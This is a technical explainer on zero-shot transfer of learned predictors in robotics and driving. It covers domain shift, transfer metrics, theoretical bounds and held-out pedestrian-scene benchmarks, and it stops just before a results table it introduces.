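# Zero-shot generalisation of learned predictors to unseen domains in robotics and driving

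## What zero-shot transfer to a new domain means

Zero-shot generalisation is the ability of a trained model to work in a new setting without training data from that setting or any adaptation to it. In robotics and automated driving, this need becomes pressing when a machine leaves the places where its builders gathered their data, such as when a taxi company opens in another city or a household robot enters a kitchen that isn't in the data. The models are learned predictors, which are fitted to data and output a forecast, an estimate or an action for the machine to use.

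One common kind of learned predictor is the motion forecaster, which predicts where other road users will go. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the standard task. The forecaster takes a graph of lanes and crosswalks plus the recent positions of nearby cars and pedestrians, and outputs a set of possible future paths for each of them, typically six, each with a confidence score. A depth estimator takes a photograph and outputs a distance for every pixel, such as 14 metres for a patch of a parked van and 31 metres for the wall behind it. A dynamics model takes the state of a body and a command and outputs the next state, for instance the joint angles of a robot arm a twentieth of a second after its motors receive a given current. A policy outputs the next action. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take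 camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and output a short sequence of arm and gripper movements.

### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is a setting with its own distribution of inputs and correct outputs, such as a city, a dataset, a home or a robot. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) studies product reviews, but its notation also applies to robotics and driving. A model is trained on examples from a source domain S, with distribution p_S, and must work in a target domain T, with distribution p_T. The two distributions may differ. Reviewers of kitchen appliances write "sturdy" where reviewers of DVDs write "thrilling", so a training set of appliance reviews contains little of the vocabulary used in DVD reviews.

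A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one met in use. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for each input stays the same. For example, a new city may have snow on the road and tighter curves, but if the same scene occurred in both cities, the same forecast would be right in both. Under concept shift, the same input has a different right output. If drivers in one city nearly always stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and drivers in another almost never do, identical recordings of a car approaching the crossing require opposite forecasts, and no amount of extra data from the first city will reveal the difference.

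Whether a change is concept shift or covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. A nearby car seen through a wide lens and a distant car seen through a long lens can produce the same picture. A change of camera is therefore concept shift for a depth estimator that receives only the pixels. If the estimator also receives the focal length, the same change is covariate shift, because the lens is unfamiliar but the relationship between picture, lens and distance stays the same.

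### How "zero-shot" changed its meaning

In machine learning, "zero-shot" first referred to new outputs. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, posed the problem of a model that must handle classes or tasks for which it has only a description and no examples. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, studied this problem using 50 kinds of animal and a table of how strongly people associate each with 85 attributes. A system learns to detect the attributes from pictures of some of the animals, and can then recognise an animal it has no pictures of by matching the attributes it detects against the table. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, used the phrase "zero-shot learning" for the same problem, in which a classifier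 must output labels missing from its training set.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) used "zero-shot" in a broader sense, for generalisation to unseen datasets, where the inputs are new but the classes need not be. It presented CLIP, a model trained to tell which caption belongs to which image. To classify a picture from any dataset, CLIP compares it with the names of that dataset's classes and picks the best match. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. However, when its developers gathered captioned images for training, their search terms included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its class names. The classes were therefore hardly new to CLIP, and the result would not count as zero-shot by the 2009 standard.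 The developers also found that fitting the wording of the class descriptions to each dataset improved results, which is already a small adaptation to the target.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines zero-shot generalisation for machines that act in terms of environments. Each environment has a context that stays fixed during an episode, such as the level of a video game or, for a car, the city, the weather and the journey. The learner may take a fixed number of samples from a set of training contexts. It must then produce a policy that maximises average reward over a set of test contexts, without training in the test environments or using any data from them. The survey rules out further training because trial and error on a real road is often too slow and too dangerous, and because whoever verifies or audits a model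 at great expense will probably have to start again after each update.

The definition does not specify how much the new domain must differ from the training domain. In Procgen, a suite of generated video games that the survey uses as an example, a policy trains on 200 levels and is then tested on new levels from the same generator. This counts as zero-shot transfer, though the change is about as small as it can be. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the term to a much larger change. They train a forecaster on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and test it on Argoverse, which another company recorded, without fine-tuning (further training on data from the target domain).

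*GE-Act 2.0*, from the robot maker AgiBot (AgiBot Research Team, 2026), uses a stricter definition. It counts a test as zero-shot if the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) gets no fine-tuning on the evaluation task, no demonstrations of it, and no per-task checkpoint selection. A single checkpoint has to run all 100 tasks in the suite with fixed settings.

The clause on checkpoint selection is needed because reporting the best of several checkpoints can inflate the result. Suppose a team has five checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 40% on a task. The team gives each one ten trials and reports the best score. That score will average about 58%, although none of the five is better than the others. Choosing a model by its results in the target domain is a form of leakage, which occurs when information about the test domain reaches the model through training data, pretraining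 data or model selection.

*GE-Act 2.0* uses a separate term, "out-of-distribution", for its claim that the test scenes, backgrounds, lighting and objects were absent from training. This distinction is worth copying because "zero-shot" restricts what builders may do with the target, while "out-of-distribution" describes how the target differs from the training data. A result can have either property without the other. Neither term implies that the skill was new to the model. AgiBot's training data included 590.8 hours of passing objects from one hand to the other, and the model succeeded at this in 70% of trials on the company's main robot. The data also included 16.4 hours of work with zips, but no version of the model operated a zip in any of 240 trials across two robots and four training-set sizes.

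### A ladder of novelty

So a claim of zero-shot transfer is incomplete until it names the target. The targets that researchers use form a rough ladder:

1. A new moment. The street is familiar and the afternoon is not. An ordinary random split of a dataset gets no further than this, and it gives an in-domain test, on new samples from a domain that was in the training data.
2. A new place in a known city, with streets whose recordings the builders kept out of training. From here on the test is cross-domain.
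3. A new city, with its own road layouts and habits, but with the same kind of car and sensors making the recording.
4. A new dataset, where the sensors, the map and the labelling rules change along with the streets.
5. A new robot body. A different arm or gripper may need a different motion for the same job.
6. A new task, which nothing in the training data shows from beginning to end.

A new dataset can change the task itself as well as the city, which is easy to overlook. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) compared three driving datasets and found that they define the task differently. In Argoverse 2, a model receives five seconds of past motion and predicts the next six. In Waymo it receives one second and predicts eight, and in nuScenes it receives two and predicts six. Map points are about half a metre apart in Waymo and about a metre apart in nuScenes. Running one model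 on all three requires homogenisation, which means converting the datasets to a common format, history length, forecast horizon and level of map detail. Feng and colleagues did this and still saw accuracy fall sharply from one dataset to another.

Some of what remains after such a conversion may have little to do with geography. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. When they used only cars cropped from five of the collections, the classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, against 20% for chance. Most of those collections drew on the internet, but they selected different images from it. One favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars. Labels differ as well, since one annotator's "grass" is another's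 "lawn", which is a concept shift introduced by the annotators. A failure on a new dataset can therefore come from the streets, the sensors or the annotators, and the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The ladder is also not a true scale, because its rungs differ in kind. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) treats each test as a change to some base task and sorts the changes by what they affect: the image, the meaning of the instruction, or the motion required. A new tablecloth affects only the image. A cup in another position affects the image and the motion. An unfamiliar object can affect all three. Under this scheme, a new gripper and a new object differ from the base task along different axes, so the gripper is not further away. In practice, a test can also be new on some rungs and not on others. The rooms and objects in AgiBot's suite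 were new, but both robot bodies were in the training data, with one of them accounting for less than 2% of the final training mixture.

### Scores for paths and for tasks

Researchers usually score forecasting models by their error in metres. Suppose a model predicts two paths for a car. After one, two and three seconds, path A is 0, 3 and 9 metres from the car's true position, and path B is 1, 2 and 3 metres from it, so their average errors are 4 and 2 metres. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the lower average, 2 metres. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the lower error at the endpoint, 3 metres. Benchmarks take the minimum over K paths, where K is usually six. Many also include a miss rate. Under the two-metre limit that Feng and colleagues use, this car counts as a miss because both endpoints are off by more than two metres.

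Neither distance depends on the probabilities the model assigned to its paths. Brier-minFDE, the main metric of Argoverse 2, accounts for them by adding (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to its best path. If the model gave B a probability of 0.2, the score is 3 + 0.64 = 3.64. With a probability of 0.9, it would be 3.01.

Taking the minimum error over six forecasts overstates how useful they are for planning, because a car must plan before anyone knows which forecast will turn out to be right. Knoche and colleagues point out that the choice of metric also shapes the models. Distance scores reward a forecaster for packing several paths close together around the most likely outcome, while Waymo's main metric, soft mAP, rewards spreading them out to cover many outcomes. DONUT, a forecaster with leading results on Argoverse 2, scored extremely poorly on soft mAP when Knoche and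 colleagues applied it to Waymo's data with its original training objective. A reader who compared the two leaderboards could easily have attributed the low score to the change of roads rather than the change of metric.

Policies are evaluated in rollouts, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of rollouts that finish the task, while a progress score gives partial credit. In the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, a robot that puts away a shoe earns 0.4 for grasping it, 0.2 for placing it partly, 0.2 more for placing it completely and 0.2 for the right orientation. If the robot does everything in three of ten rollouts, places the shoe the wrong way round in five (0.8 each) and never grips it in two, the success rate is 30% and the progress score is 70%.

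Success and progress scores can rank rollouts in opposite orders. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark on real robots, awards up to ten points a run and subtracts half a point for each retry. A run that succeeds after eight retries, spread over several stages, gets 6, while a clean run that fails at a last stage worth two points gets 8. In one AgiBot experiment with four objects on a table, the robot touched only the right object in 95% of trials but picked it up in just 37.5%, so whether that policy "generalises" depends on the measure used. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports both measures for this reason. It cautions that partial-credit rules are specific to a task, so progress scores are comparable only between systems on the same task. The difference between progress scores on two tasks therefore has little meaning.

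### Three errors and a simple rule

Suppose a forecaster has a minFDE of 1.0 metre in its home city and 1.8 metres in a new one. It may have transferred badly, or traffic in the new city may be harder for any model to predict. We can't tell which from these two errors alone, so a careful protocol adds a third. If e(S, T) is the error of a model trained on a source domain S and tested on a target domain T, the protocol reports e(S, S) and e(S, T) for the source-trained model, and e(T, T) for a model of the same kind trained on the target.

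From these come two measures that are easy to confuse:

- source-to-target drop = e(S, T) − e(S, S)
- transfer loss = e(S, T) − e(T, T)

The transfer loss is adapted from Glorot and colleagues. They always compared against a plain linear classifier trained on the target domain, so a better method could show a negative loss. Here, the transferred model and the comparison model are of the same kind, which isolates the effect of the training domain.

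Here are invented figures for a forecaster trained in one city and tested in two others, in metres of minFDE:

| | Home city | Hard city | Easy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the home city | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Model trained in the city of the test | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Constant velocity | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Source-to-target drop | – | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Transfer loss | – | 0.1 | 0.4 |

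Judged by the drop, the model transfers badly to the hard city and very well to the easy one, but judged by the transfer loss, the opposite is true. In the hard city, even a model trained on local data has an error of 1.7 metres, and the transferred model's error is only slightly higher. In the easy city, training on local data would have nearly halved the error. The two measures differ by exactly e(T, T) − e(S, S), which is how much harder the target is than the source for a model trained and tested in the same domain.

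Reversals like this happen with real data. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on ImageNet to find images that contain a person, and scored it by average precision, where 100 is perfect. It scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on five other datasets, so its score rose by more than 60% instead of dropping. But on each of the five, it did worse than a classifier trained on that dataset. On Caltech-101, an easy collection, it scored 76.7, while the classifier trained there scored 99.6. The classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 48.3 across the five. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that the gap between training and test scores can mislead, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero. They recommend judging policies primarily by performance on the test environments, with the gap as a supplement.

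Transfer loss has weaknesses too. A small target dataset produces a weak local model, which makes the transferred model look better. Averaging the differences over targets of unequal difficulty is also misleading, because 0.1 metres matters little where the local error is 1.7 metres and a lot where it is 0.2. Glorot and colleagues therefore also report a ratio, e(S, T) divided by e(T, T), which in the table is 1.06 for the hard city and 1.8 for the easy one. In robotics the larger obstacle is collecting data, because a target-trained policy requires demonstrations in the room where the test takes place. AgiBot's headline result, success in 44.1% of trials over its 100 tasks, is for a source-trained policy tested on the target. By itself it doesn't separate failures caused by unfamiliar rooms from failures on tasks that the robot would also have failed in its training rooms.

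A fourth reference point, the constant-velocity rule, takes almost no effort to compute. It predicts that a road user will continue in a straight line at its present speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres a second will be 30 metres further on in three seconds. The rule has no training data and therefore no home domain, so any change in its error between two cities comes from the cities. In the table, the model is worth using in the hard city, where its error is 1.8 metres and the rule's is 4.0. In the easy city, the model has a larger error than the rule, even though its drop looks favourable. This also happens with real forecasters. Li and colleagues found many scenarios in which constant velocity beat a leading neural forecaster, and built a system that switches between the two.

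A physical rule can also sort the test cases by difficulty. Feng and colleagues run a linear Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking and extrapolating motion, on every case and call the distance between its predicted endpoint and the true one the "Kalman difficulty". They then report errors separately for easy and hard cases, so that a model's results don't look good just because the dataset is full of straight roads. However, the rule captures only one kind of difficulty. If every car in a city turns at the same corner, a constant-velocity rule predicts the turns badly, but a model that has the map can predict them easily. The baseline should therefore be used alongside the target-trained model, not in place of it.

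## What theory says transfer requires

The source-to-target drop and the transfer loss both depend on correct answers from the target, and a company that has yet to enter a city has none. Theorists have worked out how much it could know beforehand and what it would have to assume. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an approaching car will give way, and it puts a ceiling on the target error of a source-trained model:

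e(S, T) ≤ e(S, S) + D + λ

Here e(S, S) is the model's error on the domain it was trained on, D measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ, and λ is the error of the best single model for both.

### The terms of the bound

Both D and λ depend on the model class, which is the set of all models that the chosen method could have produced. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the class achieves. If the trained model errs on 4% of source cases, D is 10 points, and the model with the smallest sum errs on 1% of source cases and 2% of target cases, then the trained model errs on at most 17% of target cases (4 + 10 + 1 + 2).

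The bound follows from three inequalities. First, the trained model's target error is at most the joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree in the target. Second, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most D. Third, the models can disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

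The source error is large when the model is weak or the task is noisy. D is large when the target contains unfamiliar inputs and the model class is flexible enough for its members to differ on them. D can be estimated without task labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the domains look alike and the estimate is zero. If it errs on 10% of the inputs from each domain, the estimate is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate D itself, the classifier must be of a kind that marks where two models in the class disagree. Torralba and Efros did something close to this when they trained a classifier to name the dataset a picture came from, and the same can be done with two driving datasets.

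λ can't be estimated from the scenes alone. Suppose two cities produce exactly the same scenes, but in 30% of them drivers in one city do the opposite of drivers in the other. D is zero, but every model is wrong on each of those scenes in one city or the other, so λ is at least 30%. The scenes would look the same if λ were zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that measuring λ usually requires some labelled target data. For motion forecasting, these labels are easy to get because the next few seconds of a recording supply them, but someone still has to make recordings in the target domain.

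Training a network so that its internal features look alike in both domains can shrink the part that can be measured but increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement on one such method, the domain-adversarial network. The best joint error achievable with its features was much higher than with those of an ordinary pretrained image network. Presumably the training had erased details that the task needed along with those that distinguished the domains.

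### Two forecasters at 100 km/h

Suppose two forecasters must predict whether a braking car will stop before it reaches the queue ahead. Both learn from a city where nobody exceeds 50 km/h and everybody brakes at 5 metres per second squared. One uses the physical rule that stopping distance equals the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The other uses a lookup table with an entry for every tenth of a km/h and returns the entry nearest to the car's speed.

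At 50 km/h the rule and the table both give a stopping distance of 19.3 metres, and they never differ by more than about 4 centimetres in the city. At 100 km/h the rule gives 77.2 metres, but the table still gives 19.3 because its nearest entry is the one for 50. If there is a queue 40 metres ahead, the rule predicts a crash, while the table predicts that the car will stop with about 20 metres to spare.

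Suppose the target is a motorway where every case is of this kind. Both forecasters have almost no error in the city, and λ is close to zero because the rule is right in both places. But D is close to 1, because the two forecasters agree on nearly everything in the city and on nothing on the motorway. The bound therefore permits an error of 100% for each of them, although the rule makes no mistakes. D and λ are properties of the whole model class, which includes the table, so the bound is no tighter for the rule than for the table.

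Theorists call this problem a lack of overlap in support, where a domain's support is the set of inputs that can occur in it. If 1% of the city's cases and half of the motorway's had been at 100 km/h, a builder could have counted each of those city cases fifty times in training. The city has no such cases, so there is nothing to reweight. One group of bounds in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) handles the missing overlap by assuming that the error is small wherever the source is uninformative, but a builder would want to know whether that is true.

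The rule extends from 50 to 100 km/h because its builder assumed that distance grows with the square of speed. If the class contains only rules of that form, any two that agree up to 50 km/h have the same deceleration, so they must also agree at 100. Narrowing a class can reduce D but never increase it. However, it can increase λ. If drivers brake more gently at high speed, for example, no single deceleration fits both domains. A neural network's architecture and training also build in assumptions, but these are much harder to identify than those in a formula.

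### When the right answer changes

Transfer can also fail through concept shift, where the same input leads to different outcomes in the two domains. A forecaster trained in France would face this in Britain if it received the positions and speeds of vehicles but no map. French drivers turn right to enter a roundabout and British drivers turn left, and without a map the input doesn't show which side of the road an approaching car is on.

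A map with lane directions resolves it, because "follow the arrows" is correct in both countries. The shift is now covariate shift, but this doesn't guarantee transfer. In the French data, following the arrows always means going anticlockwise, so a model could have learned either rule. Training on both kinds of country would separate the two rules. So would adding mirror images of the French recordings, which assumes that mirrored traffic is still valid traffic. The map doesn't help with differences it doesn't show, such as whether drivers stop for waiting pedestrians.

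A predictor could also infer the new domain's labelling rule from unlabelled inputs, such as observed traffic. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, study predictors that receive a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain along with the case to be judged. They prove that if the distribution of inputs determines the labelling rule, the ideal predictor of this kind does as well in each domain as one that knew the domain's true rule. Left-hand traffic plausibly meets this condition, because a few minutes of watching cars would show which side they drive on. However, the batch comes from the target domain, which the strict definition by Kirk and colleagues forbids. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) also notes that earlier work left open when such methods help and how to detect that they have failed.

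### What no method can promise

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions about the source and target domains: that their inputs are similar, that some model in the class has low error in both, and that the only shift between them is covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

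The motorway example shows why similarity matters. Braking follows the same laws there as in the city, and the class contains a perfect model, but the city data give no reason to prefer it to the table. A good joint model is also needed because, although a single correct rule covers both domains under covariate shift, that rule may be too complicated for the class. The model that fits best in one domain can then fit poorly in the other.

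Ben-David and colleagues also found that reweighting the source data to resemble the target is unreliable. Two tasks can look identical in the data available for training, yet reweighting can greatly improve the result in one and badly damage it in the other. In a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled ones from the target. These worst-case results establish that hard pairs of domains exist, but not whether two particular cities form such a pair.

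When low error on the target can't be guaranteed, a weaker guarantee may still be possible. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) is motivated by diagnostic tools that leading hospitals develop and remote clinics then use, and it assumes nothing about how source and target are related. Each source domain eliminates the models that perform badly on it. The learner is then guaranteed to perform about as well, on any target, as the worst remaining model. In the braking example, the city eliminates neither the rule nor the table, so the guarantee is only as good as the table. Adding ten more cities with the same speed limit would change nothing, but adding a single motorway would eliminate the table.

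The same paper shows that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data needed unless the sample is large enough to train on by itself. But if the surviving predictors are allowed to fail on a small fixed share of the sources, such as 1%, the number of labelled samples required no longer grows with the number of sources.

### Counting domains instead of samples

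Saying more about an unseen city requires assuming that it is related to the cities already seen. Blanchard and colleagues, who first published their approach in 2011, treat domains themselves as random draws. In their setup, the N training cities and the test city all come from the same distribution of cities, and each training city provides n samples. They bound the gap between the average training error and the expected error in a new city. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, and the rest shrinks as 1/√N regardless of n.

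The value of 1/√N, where N is the number of cities, is 0.5 for four cities and 0.1 for a hundred. Another million kilometres of data from the original four leaves it at 0.5. Unspecified constants multiply these figures, so they are not errors themselves, but the dependence on N isn't an artefact of the proof. If a model's error varies from city to city with a standard deviation of s, the average over four random cities has a standard error of s/2, however precisely each city's error is known.

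Blanchard's bound concerns the average error over cities. So does related work by Muandet and colleagues (2013), who look for a transformation of the data that makes the domains more alike. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) note in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 0.25 could mean perfect predictions in three quarters of the domains and entirely wrong ones in the rest. They instead require the error to stay below a threshold in all but a small share of domains, and ask how many domains a learner must see to achieve this.

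The number of domains needed for transfer grows roughly in proportion to the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that a model class can "shatter". A class shatters three cities, for example, if for every way of dividing them into two groups, some model in the class does well in one group and badly in the other. Success in two of the cities is then no evidence of success in the third. At worst, the dimension is about as large as the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a large forecaster this upper bound would be millions of cities. The true requirement may be far smaller, because the domain shattering dimension is 1 when all the domains are sufficiently alike, but relying on this would require knowing that they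 are.

In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), the number of samples required per domain falls as domains are added, but only to a fixed minimum. In this analysis, then, having many domains doesn't make up for having almost no data in each. The minimum comes from an upper bound, so it is sufficient for the guarantee, but fewer samples might also work.

### Looking for what stays the same

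With several source domains, a learner can also keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. Peters and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as invariant causal prediction. Their method searches for a set of variables that predicts the outcome with the same distribution of errors in every environment. It suits tables of meaningful variables better than pixels, and the search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

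*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks. Its opening example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong, but the difference between the countries shows that it is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes that evidence, so the method keeps the environments (here, countries) separate and looks for features that allow the same final predictor to be the best one in every environment.

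In a small example of theirs, an outcome has a cause and an effect, and the predictor can observe both. In driving, the outcome might be how hard a driver brakes, the cause how suddenly the car in front slows down, and the effect how far the braking car's nose dips. The noise has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best predictor using both variables gives the cause and the effect weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor using the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. Ordinary training gives most weight to the effect because doing so reduces the error. In the first environment, the mean squared error is 10 using the cause alone and about 0.9 using both variables. But in a city of cars with stiff suspension, the predictor that relies on the dip would fail badly.

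*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, called environmental features, have a relation to it that varies between environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. If each city is an environment and there are 50 environmental features, the method needs at least 51 cities, even with unlimited data from each. With fewer, the solution that scores best in training relies on environmental features.

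In the non-linear case, even that many training environments do not guarantee transfer. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves like the ideal one on almost all the training data and like an ordinary model trained on pooled data nearly everywhere else. It scores close to optimal on the training objective, but its accuracy falls almost to zero if the environmental correlations reverse in a new domain. They proved that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it, but its existence means that a good score on the objective is no evidence of transfer. The only remedy they offer is to have training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones, and ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

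The braking example has the same weakness. The physical rule and the table are practically the same function in cities with a 50 km/h limit, so they are equally invariant however many such cities are included. Arjovsky and colleagues compare their principle to the discovery that Newton's apple and the planets obey the same equations, but Newton had observations of the planets, whereas these cities provide little data on braking from higher speeds.

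### A guarantee for robots

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, turned the idea of domains as draws into numerical guarantees for robots. An environment here is anything outside the robot, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. The designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over policies fixed before seeing any environments. Training on N environments produces a new distribution, from which the robot draws its policy. Each rollout has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a collision. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments:

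expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. A policy tailored closely to its training environments has a large KL divergence and therefore a weaker guarantee. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, and Majumdar and colleagues then compute the final guarantee from a tighter version of the formula.

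For a simulated ground vehicle that steers between cylinders using a depth sensor, they compared the guaranteed rate of collision-free runs (with δ = 0.01) with the rate in 100,000 fresh environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The extra environments barely improved the vehicle's driving, but they brought its guaranteed performance closer to its actual performance. A simulated arm trained on 2,000 objects had a guaranteed grasping rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL term succeeded on about 78%, so the term improved the policy as well as the guarantee. A small drone trained in 1,000 simulated environments had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% and avoided the obstacles in 18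 of 20 real flights. This agreement is encouraging, but the guarantee covers only environments drawn from the simulator, which excludes real ones.

The guarantee requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments. This is easy to arrange when a program places the cylindrical obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for a different test distribution, provided that its KL divergence from the training distribution stays below a known limit. In their test, the mean obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, this version guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3%, and the measured rate was 91.8%. The ordinary guarantee, for unchanged conditions, was 93.0%. They could set the limit because they had specified both distributions. The overlap problem applies here too, because the divergence is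 infinite and the guarantee no longer holds if the new setting contains anything that was impossible in training.

The formula also gives a weak guarantee when each environment is a whole city. With eight training cities, no failures in any of them and a policy distribution identical to the prior, the tighter version guarantees a success rate of only about 45% in a new city.

### What the bounds cannot tell a practitioner

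The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't help an engineer choose between two forecasters with the same source error, such as the physical rule and the table, because D and λ are the same for every model in the class. A high bound doesn't predict failure either, since the physical rule made no errors on the motorway. A low bound would be valuable, but calculating one requires λ, or a limit on the shift, and both depend on facts about the target domain, where the engineer has no labels. Zheng's bound for new domains contains a similar term for the distance between source and target, and Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term".

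The assumption of random draws is hard to defend for cities. Companies choose where to operate, and they have reasons to start where the weather is mild, the roads are wide and the regulator is friendly. They choose the next city partly because the easier ones are taken. Even if the draws were random, the theory takes the list of domains as given without defining what counts as one. An engineer with recordings from forty districts of a single city could set N to 40 or to 1, which makes 1/√N either 0.16 or 1. The choice depends on whether the next deployment is another district or another city.

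## Tests on held-out places within one dataset

The simplest way to measure how well a predictor works in a new place is to leave some of the recorded places out of training and test on those. If one team made all the recordings, the sensors, labelling rules and file format stay the same while the place changes, so a rise in error has fewer possible causes than it would on another team's dataset. Places still differ in layout, local habits and difficulty, any of which can raise the error, so the test needs a locally trained model or the constant-velocity rule for comparison.

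### Five pedestrian scenes

Research on pedestrian forecasting has a standard test of this kind, which uses video of 1,950 people in five scenes, such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Two scenes (ETH-Uni and Hotel) come from the ETH dataset and three (Zara1, Zara2 and UCY-Uni) from the UCY dataset. A forecaster receives eight positions of a pedestrian, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Researchers train it on four scenes, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every scene.

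Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared several neural networks with the constant-velocity rule, which here just repeats a pedestrian's latest step twelve times. These are the average displacement errors in metres:

| | ETH-Uni | Hotel | Zara1 | Zara2 | UCY-Uni | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
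| Constant velocity | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| RED | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 0.67 | 1.59 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

RED and SR-LSTM were among the leading networks of the time, and the rule beat both on average, but most of the rule's lead over RED comes from Hotel. Over the other four scenes, RED's error averages 0.43 metres and the rule's 0.42, so training gave RED no advantage over the rule there and left it much less accurate on Hotel.

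The trouble with Hotel was the direction of walking. Most people there move vertically in the coordinate frame, while in the other four scenes most move horizontally. When Schöller and colleagues retrained the plain network with each pedestrian's steps as input instead of absolute positions, its error on Hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.45 metres. When they also rotated every training path by a random angle, the error fell to 0.30, close to the rule's 0.27. Rotation, like mirroring the French recordings in the roundabout example, works because the builder supplies a fact that the data don't contain, namely that people walk in much the same way whichever direction they are heading. A random split of all five scenes would have hidden the problem, because the training data would have included other people walking through Hotel.

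Schöller and colleagues also checked whether the networks used the rest of their input. With the rotations in place, cutting the plain network's history to a single step changed its average error from 0.42 to 0.41 metres. Adding the true future positions of the twelve nearest neighbours, which no real forecaster could have, gave an error of 0.44 metres. They concluded that long histories are redundant and that interactions between pedestrians either matter little or are too complex to predict. The second conclusion needs some care, because these were fairly simple networks trained on four scenes at a time and may have had too little data to learn about interactions. Schöller and colleagues expected that interactions involving vehicles might be much more predictable.

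In *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time*, Baumann, Wiese and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster, Myriad, on ten million video clips from the internet, using an automatic tracker to follow points in each clip. They tested it on four of the five scenes without training on any of them, leaving out UCY-Uni because its video was missing. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of 20 guesses. Trajectron++ is a forecaster trained on ETH and UCY data, and the last row is the constant-velocity rule with random changes of direction, as Schöller and colleagues ran it.

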